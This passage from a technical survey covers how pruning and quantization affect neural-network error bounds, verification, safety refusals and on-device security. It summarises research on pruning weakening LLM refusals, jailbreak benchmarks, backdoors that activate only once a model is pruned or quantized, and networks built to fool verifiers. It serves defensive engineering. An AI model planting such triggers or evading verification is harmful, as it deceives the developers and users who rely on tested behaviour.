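For δ = 0.9 this is 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 it is 4.6. If pruning can lower the lead by at most 1, a lead of 2.2 stays at 1.2 or more, and the answer doesn't change. A bound on the difference is now useful, and the developer can try to prove the property over a much larger region. VeryDiff certified 327 per cent more of these cases than α,β-CROWN.

This certificate relies on the original network's confidence, which may be misplaced. It doesn't cover inputs where that confidence is below δ, so an attacker can evade it by finding such an input within the box.

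Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that pruning remains harder to verify than quantization. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to save time when checking a compressed network by reusing parts of a proof about the original, namely the combinations of active and silent neurons that the proof ruled out. Many of these parts still applied after quantization, but pruning changed the network's internal behaviour more, so the tool had to search further. The paper also acknowledges that the tool's overall speed may not be satisfactory, largely because of its conventional solver.

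*SimCert* (2026) notes that most quantization methods keep a network's architecture and so suit existing differential verifiers, and it suggests that pruning methods which alter the architecture do not. This is less of an obstacle when pruning deletes neurons, because a developer can add them back with zero weights for the check. *SimCert* instead offers a probabilistic certificate of similarity, which is only a distributional guarantee if the probability refers to randomly drawn inputs.

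### How the certificate compares with the coreset bound

The neuron-coreset theorem gives a bound before the network is pruned, so the bound must cover many possible random draws and weights. A differential verifier checks one finished pair of networks, however the developer chose what to remove. The developer can therefore run it after fine-tuning, and its result has no failure probability.

The certificate can be much tighter because it covers a small region. Take the invented layer of 300 neurons, with 30 neurons kept and their outgoing weights raised from 0.05 to 0.5. The coreset bound on the error was 250 for a single input. A developer can instead run both networks on an image and measure the error there exactly. If each pixel may then change by up to 3/255, no neuron's output can change by more than

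28 × 3/255 ≈ 0.33.

The 270 deleted neurons each had an outgoing weight of 0.05, and the weights of the 30 survivors changed by 0.45. The error anywhere in the box therefore differs from the measured one by at most

(270 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.45) × 0.33 ≈ 9.

This bound took one line of arithmetic, and a verifier that tracks which neurons are active could tighten it. The bound may still be too large to confirm an answer, particularly if the error at the image is already large. For changes of 8/255, it rises to about 24.

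But this certificate covers only one image and its close neighbours, while the coreset theorem covers every input up to a given norm. Certificates around a hundred test images don't cover the next image a camera takes, and a small device could hardly run a verifier on every image it receives.

The restriction matters less for a controller with few inputs. Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff and NeuroDiff on 45 networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden neurons and only five inputs, such as the speed of each aircraft and the distance between them. The boxes cover whole ranges of flight conditions rather than small changes to one example. The networks' scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For one such range of conditions, NeuroDiff proved in about nine minutes that the difference never exceeded 0.05 for any of the 45 networks. It proved a limit of 0.01 for 41 of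 them in just over three hours.

These networks had also only been reduced to 16-bit precision, so a pruned controller would probably need a looser limit or more time. But its developer could divide the full operating range into boxes and certify each one. A photograph classifier has thousands of inputs, and no practical number of boxes covers all the images it might receive, so its developer has to rely mainly on searching for images on which the two networks' outputs differ.

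## Pruning language models with calibration text

Language models have billions of weights, far more than the networks in the verification experiments, and retraining them after pruning is usually too expensive. Developers therefore often prune them in a single pass, using a calibration sample of ordinary text. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) introduced one such method, also called SparseGPT, and *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced another, called Wanda. The usual sample is 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

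### How the two methods choose weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a linear layer receives a vector x and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Each row of W produces one output, and each column applies to one number in x, called a feature. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs on the calibration text. Row X_j holds the values of feature j for all the tokens in that text.

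In this notation, the Wanda score from the first section is |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of W and leaves the others unchanged. The norm matters because a few features in large language models are about a hundred times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these features can affect the output more than a large weight on a smaller feature, but magnitude pruning ignores feature size.

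Calibration text makes a big difference in practice. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning ruined OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, once it removed more than 30 per cent of them, while SparseGPT could remove up to 60 per cent with little loss. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from LLaMA-7B, which had an average accuracy of 60.0 per cent on seven tasks. Accuracy fell to 46.9 per cent with magnitude pruning, 54.2 with Wanda and 54.9 with SparseGPT. On the larger LLaMA-65B, it fell by only 0.3 points with Wanda and by 4.2 with magnitude pruning.

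SparseGPT also repairs the weights that remain. It looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that makes ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, which is a least-squares problem. Let

H = XXᵀ + λI.

The matrix XXᵀ records how strongly each pair of features varies together on the sample, and λ is a small damping term that keeps the calculation stable. If SparseGPT deletes weight w_m from a row, the best correction to the whole row is

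−(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · (column m of H⁻¹).

This correction sets w_m to zero and adjusts the other weights to compensate. The deletion adds w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm to the squared error (including the damping term), so SparseGPT uses this increase as the weight's score. Sun and colleagues show that the score becomes the square of Wanda's if λ is zero and H is diagonal, meaning the features are unrelated on the sample. To save time, SparseGPT works through the matrix from left to right, chooses deletions in blocks of 128 columns, and corrects only the weights to the right of each deleted one.

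### Error on the sample and on any input

Let ΔW = Ŵ − W be the total change in the weights, including any repairs. The layer's output on an input x then changes by ΔW x. A singular value decomposition breaks ΔW into perpendicular input directions v_k and factors σ_k, where σ_k measures how much ΔW stretches an input along v_k. For any x,

‖ΔW x‖² = Σ_k σ_k² (v_k · x)².

Adding this up over the calibration inputs gives the error on the sample:

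‖ΔW X‖² = Σ_k σ_k² ‖v_kᵀX‖².

If the calibration text never produces an input with a component along v_k, that direction adds nothing to the sample error, however large σ_k is. The worst case over all inputs of norm at most β is instead

max ‖ΔW x‖ = β σ_max(ΔW),

where σ_max, the largest of the σ_k, is the operator norm of ΔW. An attacker reaches this error by sending an input of length β along the corresponding direction.

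For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2.0 and 0.5, and the calibration sample consists of the inputs (0.08, 1) and (0.06, 0). The feature norms are then 0.1 and 1, so Wanda gives the weights scores of 0.2 and 0.5 and deletes the first, even though it is the larger weight. The table compares the possible deletions, with λ set to zero for the repairs.

| Change | New weights | Error on the sample | Worst error for inputs of norm 1 |
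|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 2.0, no repair (Wanda) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Delete 0.5, no repair (magnitude pruning) | 2.0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delete 2.0, then repair | 0 and 0.66 | 0.12 | 2.01 |
| Delete 0.5, then repair | 6.0 and 0 | 0.30 | 4.03 |

Wanda's choice is better for text like the sample but worse for an attacker's input. On the input (1, 0), whose norm is no larger than that of the first calibration input, the original neuron outputs 2 and Wanda's version outputs 0. A weight's score is exactly the sample error if Wanda deletes only that weight from its row. If it deletes several, their errors can add up or cancel, which SparseGPT takes into account.

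Repair reduces the error on the sample but can increase the worst case. In the last row of the table, the surviving weight has to make up for a feature ten times as large as its own, so it rises from 2.0 to 6.0. This cuts the sample error from 0.50 to 0.30 and raises the worst case eightfold. SparseGPT would delete the 2.0 weight instead in this example, but the same growth can happen in a layer where it has to delete a weight on a large feature. A worst-case bound therefore requires calculating σ_max from all the changes to the matrix, not only the deleted weights.

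In a large layer, the error on the calibration sample can be far smaller than the worst-case error, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a square weight matrix has independent, normally distributed entries, and half of the input features are close to zero on the sample. At 50 per cent sparsity, Wanda deletes nearly all the weights on those features, so its sample error is close to zero. By a standard result on random matrices, its worst-case error is about 85 per cent of the largest output the original layer can produce from inputs of the same norm. Magnitude pruning has a worst-case error of only about 27 per cent by the same measure, but its sample error is also about 27 per cent of the layer's usual output. Trained weights are not random, so a real layer may differ considerably.

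The worst case over all vectors may also overstate what an attacker can do. The attacker enters text, which the earlier layers process before it reaches this one, and perhaps no text produces an input like (1, 0). However, the developer can often find β easily, because most language models rescale the vectors to a limited norm before many of their linear layers.

### Error bounds for repair based on a sample

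Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, prove error bounds for OPTQ, also known as GPTQ. OPTQ rounds weights instead of deleting them, but it corrects the remaining weights in much the same way as SparseGPT. Let w be a row of N weights, q its rounded version and s the gap between neighbouring rounded values. If OPTQ can use as many rounded values as it needs, the bounds are equivalent to

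‖(w − q)X‖ ≤ (s/2) √(‖X‖² + Nλ)

‖w − q‖ ≤ (s/2) √(‖X‖²/λ + N),

where ‖X‖² is the sum of all the squared entries of X. Neither bound involves a probability.

The upper of the two bounds covers only the calibration inputs. The lower one limits the change in the weights, so it also covers inputs outside the sample. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the output changes by at most β‖w − q‖ for every input of norm at most β.

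This worst-case guarantee is weak, however. With OPTQ's recommended damping of 1 per cent of the average squared feature norm, or λ = 0.01‖X‖²/N, the bound on ‖w − q‖ is about 5s√N. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value, without any data, guarantees a bound of s√N/2, which is ten times smaller. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which ‖w − q‖ grows in proportion to s√N, so a sharper proof could not remove that growth.

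More damping protects against unusual inputs but increases the error on the sample. If pruning removes the 0.5 weight from the two-weight neuron and the repair uses OPTQ's recommended λ, the surviving weight rises to 4.7 instead of 6.0. The worst-case error falls from 4.03 to 2.70, and the sample error rises from 0.30 to 0.33.

Zhang and colleagues also consider new inputs drawn at random, for which the expected squared error equals the average squared error on the sample plus a term that depends on how well the sample's XXᵀ matches the data distribution. This result helps explain why representative calibration text works well, but it is not a worst-case guarantee.

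They bound each individual output with high probability for a version of OPTQ that rounds at random. This is useful when the layer's outputs are the final scores, because the developer can compare the bound with the margin. They prove both kinds of bound for Qronos, a newer method that also corrects for errors from earlier layers. These bounds again apply to the calibration inputs.

The bounds don't carry over directly to SparseGPT. OPTQ changes a weight by at most s/2 when it rounds it, but SparseGPT removes the whole weight, which earlier corrections may have enlarged. The algebra behind the proof does give an exact formula for SparseGPT without damping. For each deleted weight, the developer multiplies its value at the time of deletion by the distance between its feature and the nearest combination of the features to its right. The squared sample error is the sum of the squares of these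 products. When SparseGPT deletes the 2.0 in the example, the distance is 0.06, and 2.0 × 0.06 gives the error of 0.12 in the table. But a developer can only calculate this error after pruning, and the formula doesn't cover inputs outside the sample. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that extends bounds for a related rounding method to pruning, and those bounds also depend on the calibration data.

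### How much the choice of text matters

Wanda's and SparseGPT's developers considered their methods robust to the choice of calibration text. Williams and Aletras (2023) tested this in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They pruned nine models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT families to 2:4 sparsity, using ten separate calibration samples from each of five text sources.

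Accuracy on individual tasks could vary even between calibration samples from the same source. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-7B using each of ten samples from C4, the model's accuracy ranged from 52.7 to 61.7 per cent on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and from 66.4 to 73.0 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions. RTE is a small test, so its range is less reliable. Average accuracy over all the tasks barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Changing the source had a larger effect on some models. Vicuna-7B averaged 52.7 per cent when SparseGPT used news articles and 56.3 per cent when it used filtered web text, compared with 64.3 per cent before pruning.

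The choice of calibration text matters more as the developer removes more weights. Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, pruned DCLM-7B, a model whose training data is public, using calibration text from four sources. With the Wanda pruning method, the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst source was below 0.1 points at sparsities under 50 per cent, 0.5 points at 50 per cent and 2.3 points at 60 per cent. The model's own training data worked best at 2:4 sparsity. Wikipedia worked worst despite its high quality, probably because it resembled the training data least.

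Increasing the sample from 64 passages to 2,048 did not close the gap. Ji and colleagues found that it changed average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. This fits the earlier point that more inputs from one distribution can't supply what that distribution lacks. For two of the four sources, Wanda did worse at 60 per cent sparsity than magnitude pruning, which uses no text.

All these averages come mainly from tests of common sense and reading, so they can hide much larger losses elsewhere. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured four kinds of ability separately in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. The table shows the scores of LLaMA-3.1-8B with 60 per cent of its weights removed and no fine-tuning, as percentages of the original model's scores. MetaMath is a collection of maths problems, and the balanced mix takes equal shares of general text, common-sense questions,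 code and maths.

| Method | Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| SparseGPT | Balanced mix | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Wanda | C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Wanda | Balanced mix | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Magnitude | None | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

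A model pruned by SparseGPT with C4 can hardly write code, but it scores about as well on common sense as the one pruned with the balanced mix. A developer who tests only common sense would not notice the damage to coding. The cause is probably the same as for neuron 4 in the four-neuron network. Features that respond mainly to code respond weakly to web pages, so the weights on them get low scores.

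The effect was also large on Qwen2.5-7B, where SparseGPT preserved 6.3 per cent of the coding score with C4 and 62.9 per cent with the balanced mix. The choice of calibration text mattered less at lower sparsity. With 30 per cent of the weights removed from the LLaMA model, the average over the four abilities was 93.3 per cent with C4 and 97.9 per cent with the mix.

Magnitude pruning, which uses no data, did even worse on average for both models, so avoiding data doesn't solve this problem. Ji and colleagues found otherwise on DCLM-7B, so whether magnitude pruning does worse than a poorly calibrated method seems to depend on the model and the tests. In these experiments, the choice of text also affected SparseGPT more than Wanda. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) reports the same pattern for Gemma 2B, whose accuracy varied by 7.5 points between sources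 with SparseGPT and by 3.2 points with Wanda. A plausible explanation is that SparseGPT uses the sample both to choose which weights to keep and to adjust their values. Ji and colleagues credit *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) with showing that such adjustment can overfit the calibration text.

Calibration text on one subject can protect one ability but damage another. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Calibrating on maths solutions preserved more mathematical ability than calibrating on ordinary training text, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of several sciences, was 2.2 points lower. The best calibration text was the model's own step-by-step reasoning.

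Other researchers have also had models write their own calibration text, which helps when the training data is secret. Xu and colleagues asked each model for text of all four kinds and filtered the results. With SparseGPT, the filtered text came within 1.7 points of the balanced mix on the LLaMA model and beat it by 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B. But the developer still has to list the abilities that matter, and the method does not deliberately protect any others.

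### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and ordinary calibration text contains few such requests. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) measured how pruning affects refusals in three ordinary models. They sent each model 300 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. Wanda and SparseGPT used Wikipedia text for calibration. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

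| Model | Not pruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 20% | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 17.3 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7.3 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |

Removing a fifth of the weights made no clear difference. Removing half roughly doubled or tripled the rate of harmful answers from the Qwen and Llama models, while the small increases for OLMo could be due to chance. All three models became clearly less safe at 2:4 sparsity, even though it removes the same share of weights as ordinary 50 per cent pruning. The 2:4 pattern leaves less freedom to keep important weights that sit close together. Developers who want the speedup that some chips offer for this pattern therefore need to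 test refusals separately.

These results don't show that using data causes the loss, because the table has no data-independent method to compare at 50 per cent pruning. Egashira and colleagues left out magnitude pruning at that level because it damaged the models too badly.

Removing whole blocks of layers from small models also made their refusals less reliable. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They used 126 calibration examples to find the blocks that changed their input least, and removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks. Their safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts that a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers, so a model that never refuses scores 50 per cent. Before any retraining, the pruned models kept 29 to 64 per cent of the original models'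 margin above 50 per cent.

Part of this drop may reflect general damage to the models. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of 27 set phrases appeared near its start, so a garbled answer counted as a failure to refuse. The same models kept at most 7 per cent of their original maths score. Egashira and colleagues counted harmful answers instead. This avoids the problem, but a badly damaged model can look safe because it can no longer give useful help.

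Pruning can also make a model refuse more often if the developer chooses which weights to remove for that purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights linked to unsafe behaviour. On one set of harmful prompts, the method raised the refusal rate from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent. The pruned model was less likely to produce the opening words of an unsafe answer and more likely to produce those of a refusal.

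Another method of this kind had mixed results. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) tested models on 2,250 prompts that combine harmful tasks with tricks for getting around refusals. With half its weights removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted 91.6 per cent of them, slightly more than the unpruned model did with an added safety instruction. Vicuna-7B, pruned the same way, resisted only 6.3 per cent, though this was still more than the unpruned model did.

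These gains are consistent with the losses under Wanda and SparseGPT because the methods have different objectives. As with HYDRA on attacked images, the behavior a pruned model keeps depends on the objective the developer chose. Wanda and SparseGPT aim to reproduce each layer's output on the calibration text, and doing so on text from Wikipedia does little to protect refusals.

Egashira and colleagues showed that a malicious publisher can also release a model that behaves normally until a user prunes it and then gives harmful or manipulated answers. Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT all triggered this behaviour. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration data, so choosing a data-independent rule does not protect against this attack.

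## Preparing a pruned network for a small device

A company that runs a network on its own servers can keep the weights secret, limit how often anyone queries the network, and replace it quickly. A developer who builds the network into a phone app, a camera or a microcontroller loses most of this control. Attackers can buy the product and study it for as long as they like, so the developer has to find the network's weaknesses before shipping the product.

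### What changes when the attacker owns a copy

Anyone who downloads an app also downloads any network inside it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41 per cent of those with models on the device did not protect them. Encryption often fails too, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that *Mind Your Weight(s)* could extract 66 per cent of the protected models.

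Phone formats leave out the functions that compute gradients, but this does little to stop attackers. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool that converted 226 of 244 models from Android apps into a form that supports gradients. They then attacked nine image classifiers. At the largest attack size tested, attacks computed on the converted models succeeded on at least 96 per cent of images, compared with between 2 and 41 per cent for attacks computed on similar public models, the usual substitute.

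In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) did the same to SafetyCore, a widely used Android service that blurs images containing nudity in Google's messaging app. The researchers extracted its network and altered harmless photographs so that a real phone blurred them. They say the same method can stop the service from blurring explicit images, but they don't show this. All Android devices share the same network, so an attacker only has to extract it once.

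Attackers can also fool a network without having its weights. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, fed 50,000 images into a microcontroller through its camera connection, read the predictions from an output pin and trained a substitute network on them. They calculated that this takes between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. Nothing on such a device monitors the queries. Images altered to fool the substitute, with changes limited to 8/255, lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier from 85.3 to 38.0 per cent. A person detector's accuracy fell less, from 86.1 to 73.4 per cent, but its substitute was less accurate, so an attacker with the real weights would probably do better.

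These networks were quantized but, as far as the papers report, not pruned. The experiments therefore show how vulnerable a network on a device is, but not whether pruning makes it more vulnerable.

Owning a copy does not give the attacker control over the inputs to another person's device. *SoK*, a review of attacks on mobile AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), calls such control a strong assumption because phone users normally choose their own inputs. It is a much weaker assumption for a camera in a public place, since anyone who walks past supplies part of the image. Huckelberry and colleagues warn of stickers and printed clothing that would fool a detector whenever they were in view, but they tested only digital images.

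A weakness may also remain for years after it is discovered, because many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update. ETSI (2026), the European standards body, describes its new AI security standard as covering a system's whole life cycle. If a device can't be updated, most of the security work has to happen before it is sold.

Limited memory and computing power rule out many defences on small devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey which found that masking, obfuscation and encrypted connections need too much computation for microcontrollers, while adversarial training and secure boot remain feasible. Secure boot makes a device refuse software that the manufacturer has not signed. Running several networks and taking a vote is rarely practical either, because three networks, each pruned to a third of the original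 size, together need as much memory as the original.

### State the allowed inputs and the tolerable error

The developer should decide which attacks the network must withstand before choosing a pruning method. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which make a useful checklist. For a device on sale, it is safest to assume that the attacker knows all the weights. The attacker's capabilities depend on the product. An attacker may be able to make small changes to a digital image, place a printed pattern in view of the camera, or feed the network any input that the sensor can produce.

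The tolerable error ε depends on the original network's margins. If the margin is above 2 on 95 per cent of validation images, an approximation error below 1 can't change the answer on any of these images, so ε = 1 is a reasonable target. If most margins are below 0.2, the developer needs an ε below 0.1 and should expect to remove much less of the network.

### Enforce the range on the device

A device that relies on a bound for inputs of norm at most β has to check the norm immediately before the first layer, because preprocessing can change it. An image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has a norm of at most 28. If the software then subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25, as many image pipelines do in some form, the values range from −2 to 2 and the norm can reach 56. A certificate for β = 28 would then not cover many ordinary images.

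An 8-bit input format keeps each value within a fixed range without extra computation, because it can't represent values outside that range. Enforcing a tighter limit on the norm requires summing the squares of the inputs. For 784 pixels this takes 784 multiplications, compared with 235,200 in the first layer of an unpruned LeNet-300-100.

Scaling down an input whose norm exceeds the limit β can be dangerous. Suppose β is √10 for the four-neuron alarm network, which has a threshold of 10. The input (6, 2) gives an output of 16, which should raise the alarm, but scaling it down to the allowed norm gives (3, 1), whose output of 8 does not. A safety device should therefore reject the input and treat the rejection as a fault that needs attention. If the device simply ignored such inputs, an attacker could use them to prevent detection.

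Attackers can delete the range check from their own copy, but this doesn't help them against someone else's device unless they can also change that device's software. Huang and colleagues describe such an attack, which adds malicious code to an app's image processing and repackages the app. The check should therefore be part of the signed software.

### Prune, fine-tune and then quantize

The choice of pruning method depends first on the chip. On an ordinary processor, the developer should remove whole neurons or filters, and scattered weights only if the chip and its software can skip them. If attackers may manipulate the inputs, a method that uses attacked images when choosing weights, such as HYDRA, is better. Otherwise, a data-dependent method works well if the calibration sample covers the conditions in which people will use the device.

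Fine-tuning comes next, and any bound proved for the pruned network before fine-tuning no longer applies afterwards. The training program has to hold the deleted weights at zero, or they will become nonzero again. Adversarial training also belongs at this stage. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested six defences on small networks for microcontrollers and found that those built into training need no extra computation on the device. Whenever such a defence protected the full-precision network, it also protected the 8-bit and 16-bit versions.

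Quantization should come last, after pruning. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) proves, for magnitude pruning and a common form of quantization, that pruning first adds no error beyond what the two steps cause separately. Quantizing first may add extra error.

Suppose a developer has to delete one of two weights, 0.26 and 0.34, and quantize the other to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Pruning first deletes 0.26, and quantization then rounds 0.34 to 0.3, for a total change of 0.26 + 0.04 = 0.30. Quantizing first rounds both weights to 0.3, so pruning may then delete the one that was 0.34, for a total change of 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.38. *SQuantizer* (2018) gives another reason to prune first, which is that magnitude pruning after quantization removes the smallest values and leaves some of the few available levels unused.

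### What rounding the weights can change

Quantization has a simple worst-case guarantee, which pruning generally lacks. If neighbouring weight values are Δ apart, rounding moves each weight by at most Δ/2. For a neuron with inputs x_j, therefore,

change in the neuron's sum ≤ (Δ/2) · Σ_j |x_j|.

With 8-bit weights between −1 and 1, the rounding step Δ is about 2/255, or 0.0078. Rounding changes each weight by at most half of that, so if 784 inputs all equal 1, their weighted sum changes by at most 0.0039 × 784 ≈ 3.1. This bound is calculated without sampling any data, and it holds with certainty.

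The true worst case is usually smaller, because some weights round up and others round down. An attacker would make the pixels white where the errors have one sign and black elsewhere. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, this changes the sum by about 0.8. A developer who has the weights from before and after rounding can calculate the exact worst case for pixels between 0 and 1 by adding up the positive and negative errors separately and taking whichever total is larger in size.

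Deleting a large weight does far more damage than rounding it. If a weight of 1 multiplies an input of 1, deleting it changes the sum by 1, about 255 times as much as rounding it could. Deleting four such weights can change the sum more than rounding all 784. Pruning also makes the rounding bound smaller, since a deleted weight needs no rounding. With 90 per cent of the weights gone, only 78 remain and the bound falls to about 0.3. But if the 706 deleted weights had the same sign and an average size of 0.05, deleting them can change the sum by 35.

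The rounding bound depends on two details of the file format. Guyomard and colleagues give the usual formula,

stored value = clip(round(w/s + z)),

where s is the step Δ, z is the whole number that stands for zero, and "clip" replaces anything outside the 8-bit range with the nearest value inside it. Clipping breaks the bound. If the format covers −1 to 1, a weight of 1.8 becomes 1, an error of 0.8, or about 200 times the rounding limit. The developer can widen the range instead, but one weight of 6, such as the repaired weight in the earlier SparseGPT example, would make every step six times as large and raise the bound from 3.1 to about 18.

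Zero must also be one of the available values. If a developer spaces 256 values evenly from −1 to 1, the closest to zero are about 0.004 on either side, so every deleted weight becomes a small nonzero number. Using a whole number for z prevents this.

Microcontroller software usually rounds the activations as well, and the developer often sets their range by running sample inputs. This can cause errors on the same inputs where data-dependent pruning fails. On the calibration inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1), the unpruned four-neuron network outputs 8 and 6. If the developer sets the output range to 0–8, the quantized network outputs 8 at (1, 3) instead of 14, and an alarm set at 10 can never sound. Calculating the range from the weights and β avoids this but makes the rounding steps larger.

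### Test the file that ships

Testing an earlier version of the network can miss faults that appear only in the final file. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that becomes active only when someone converts the full-precision network to 8 bits.

A formal proof about a network may not hold on the device. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the device's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, but small rounding differences can still invalidate a proof that succeeds only narrowly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests quantized networks as one solution, since adding whole numbers gives the same total in any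 order, as long as the total fits in memory.

If the verifier can't read the quantized file, the developer can certify the fine-tuned network and add the effect of rounding. Suppose the fine-tuned network's scores are proven to stay within 0.4 of the original's in some region, and that rounding the weights and activations, carried through all the layers, changes each score by at most another 0.3. The quantized network's scores are then within 0.7 of the original's, so the two networks give the same answer wherever in that region the original's top score leads the next by more than 1.4.

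Attack tests need similar care, because rounding can make a vulnerable network look robust. A quantized network's output changes in steps, so a small change to the input often leaves the output the same, and an attack that relies on small changes can't tell how to alter the input. Huckelberry and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Costa and Pinto of two attacks. ZOO, which estimates gradients from the output scores, lowered the accuracy of a full-precision network from 88.3 to 24.7 per cent but left the 8-bit version at 87.5 per cent. The Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, lowered the 8-bit version to 6.5 per cent, although it made larger changes to the images.

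The developer should therefore convert the stored weights back to ordinary numbers, use gradients to attack that copy, and run the altered images on the device, as Guyomard and colleagues did. An attack that uses only the device's answers is a useful second test. The converted copy is normally a good stand-in. In the nine classifiers that Zhou and colleagues attacked, its accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original file's.

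Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and by 44.6 on the full-precision one. These similar drops don't support their conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. A simpler reading is that quantization barely changed how vulnerable the network was but defeated some of the attacks that people use to measure vulnerability.

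The last tests compare the final file with the original network. The developer should run both on ordinary inputs and search for inputs on which they disagree. If there are few inputs or the regions are small, the developer should also try to prove that the two never disagree there.

### A keyword spotter

Suppose a lamp's microcontroller runs a pruned network that detects the words "lights on". If the network misses them, the user repeats them, and if it detects them by mistake, the lamp turns on when nobody asked. An attacker who can play a carefully altered sound near the lamp could usually just say "lights on", so protection against adversarial inputs is worth very little here.

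The developer should use structured pruning with a varied calibration sample, then fine-tune and quantize the network. The remaining effort should go into recordings with different accents, distances and background noises, and the developer should score the network separately for each group of speakers.

Testing the final file gives a better distributional guarantee than the coreset theorems can. If the pruned network matches the original on 3,000 independent recordings, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the two disagree on at most 0.1 per cent of similar recordings. That rate is low enough for missed keywords but not for false activations, because a device that checks the sound once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would switch the lamp on about 86 times. If the network ran on three days of typical background sound without a false activation,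 that would support a limit of about one a day.

If the pruned network fails these tests, a larger network is worth the extra memory only if users would notice the difference. For a lamp, a server fallback isn't worth the loss of privacy. If the same words unlock a door, the small network should only wake a larger system, on a phone or a server, that checks who is speaking before unlocking the door.

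### A camera that stops a machine

Suppose a camera has to stop a robot arm when a person comes within reach. A missed person could be badly hurt, while a false alarm interrupts work for a few seconds. Average accuracy is a poor guide, and so is closeness to the original network, which may itself miss someone who is crouching or carrying a large box.

A worst-case bound can be worth having in this case because the developer can use it to set the alarm threshold. If pruning lowers the score by at most ε in some region, lowering the threshold by ε ensures that, within that region, the pruned network raises the alarm whenever the original would. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

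In the four-neuron network, keeping neuron 4 is clearly better than deleting it, because deletion would force the developer to lower the alarm threshold too far. If each number in the input (2, 1) can change by up to 1, deleting the neuron can lower the output by 3, so the threshold has to fall from 10 to 7. The ordinary input (3, 1), with an output of 8, would then set off the alarm. Across all inputs with a norm up to √10, the output can fall by 13.4. Covering them all would require a threshold below zero, and the arm would never move.

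For the real camera, too, the developer should start with an adversarially trained network that fits on the best affordable chip, and prune it only if it is still too slow. After pruning, it is most valuable to search for people whom the original network detects and the final file misses, and to test with real people in the actual workplace. Certificates around a few images add little here. If the search still finds missed people after one or two rounds of repair, a larger network and a more expensive chip are the better choice.

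A server is a poor fallback for this camera. If a reply takes 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 60 centimetres in that time. The arm needs a second safeguard that doesn't use a neural network, such as a light curtain, and the arm should stop if the camera fails or rejects an image.

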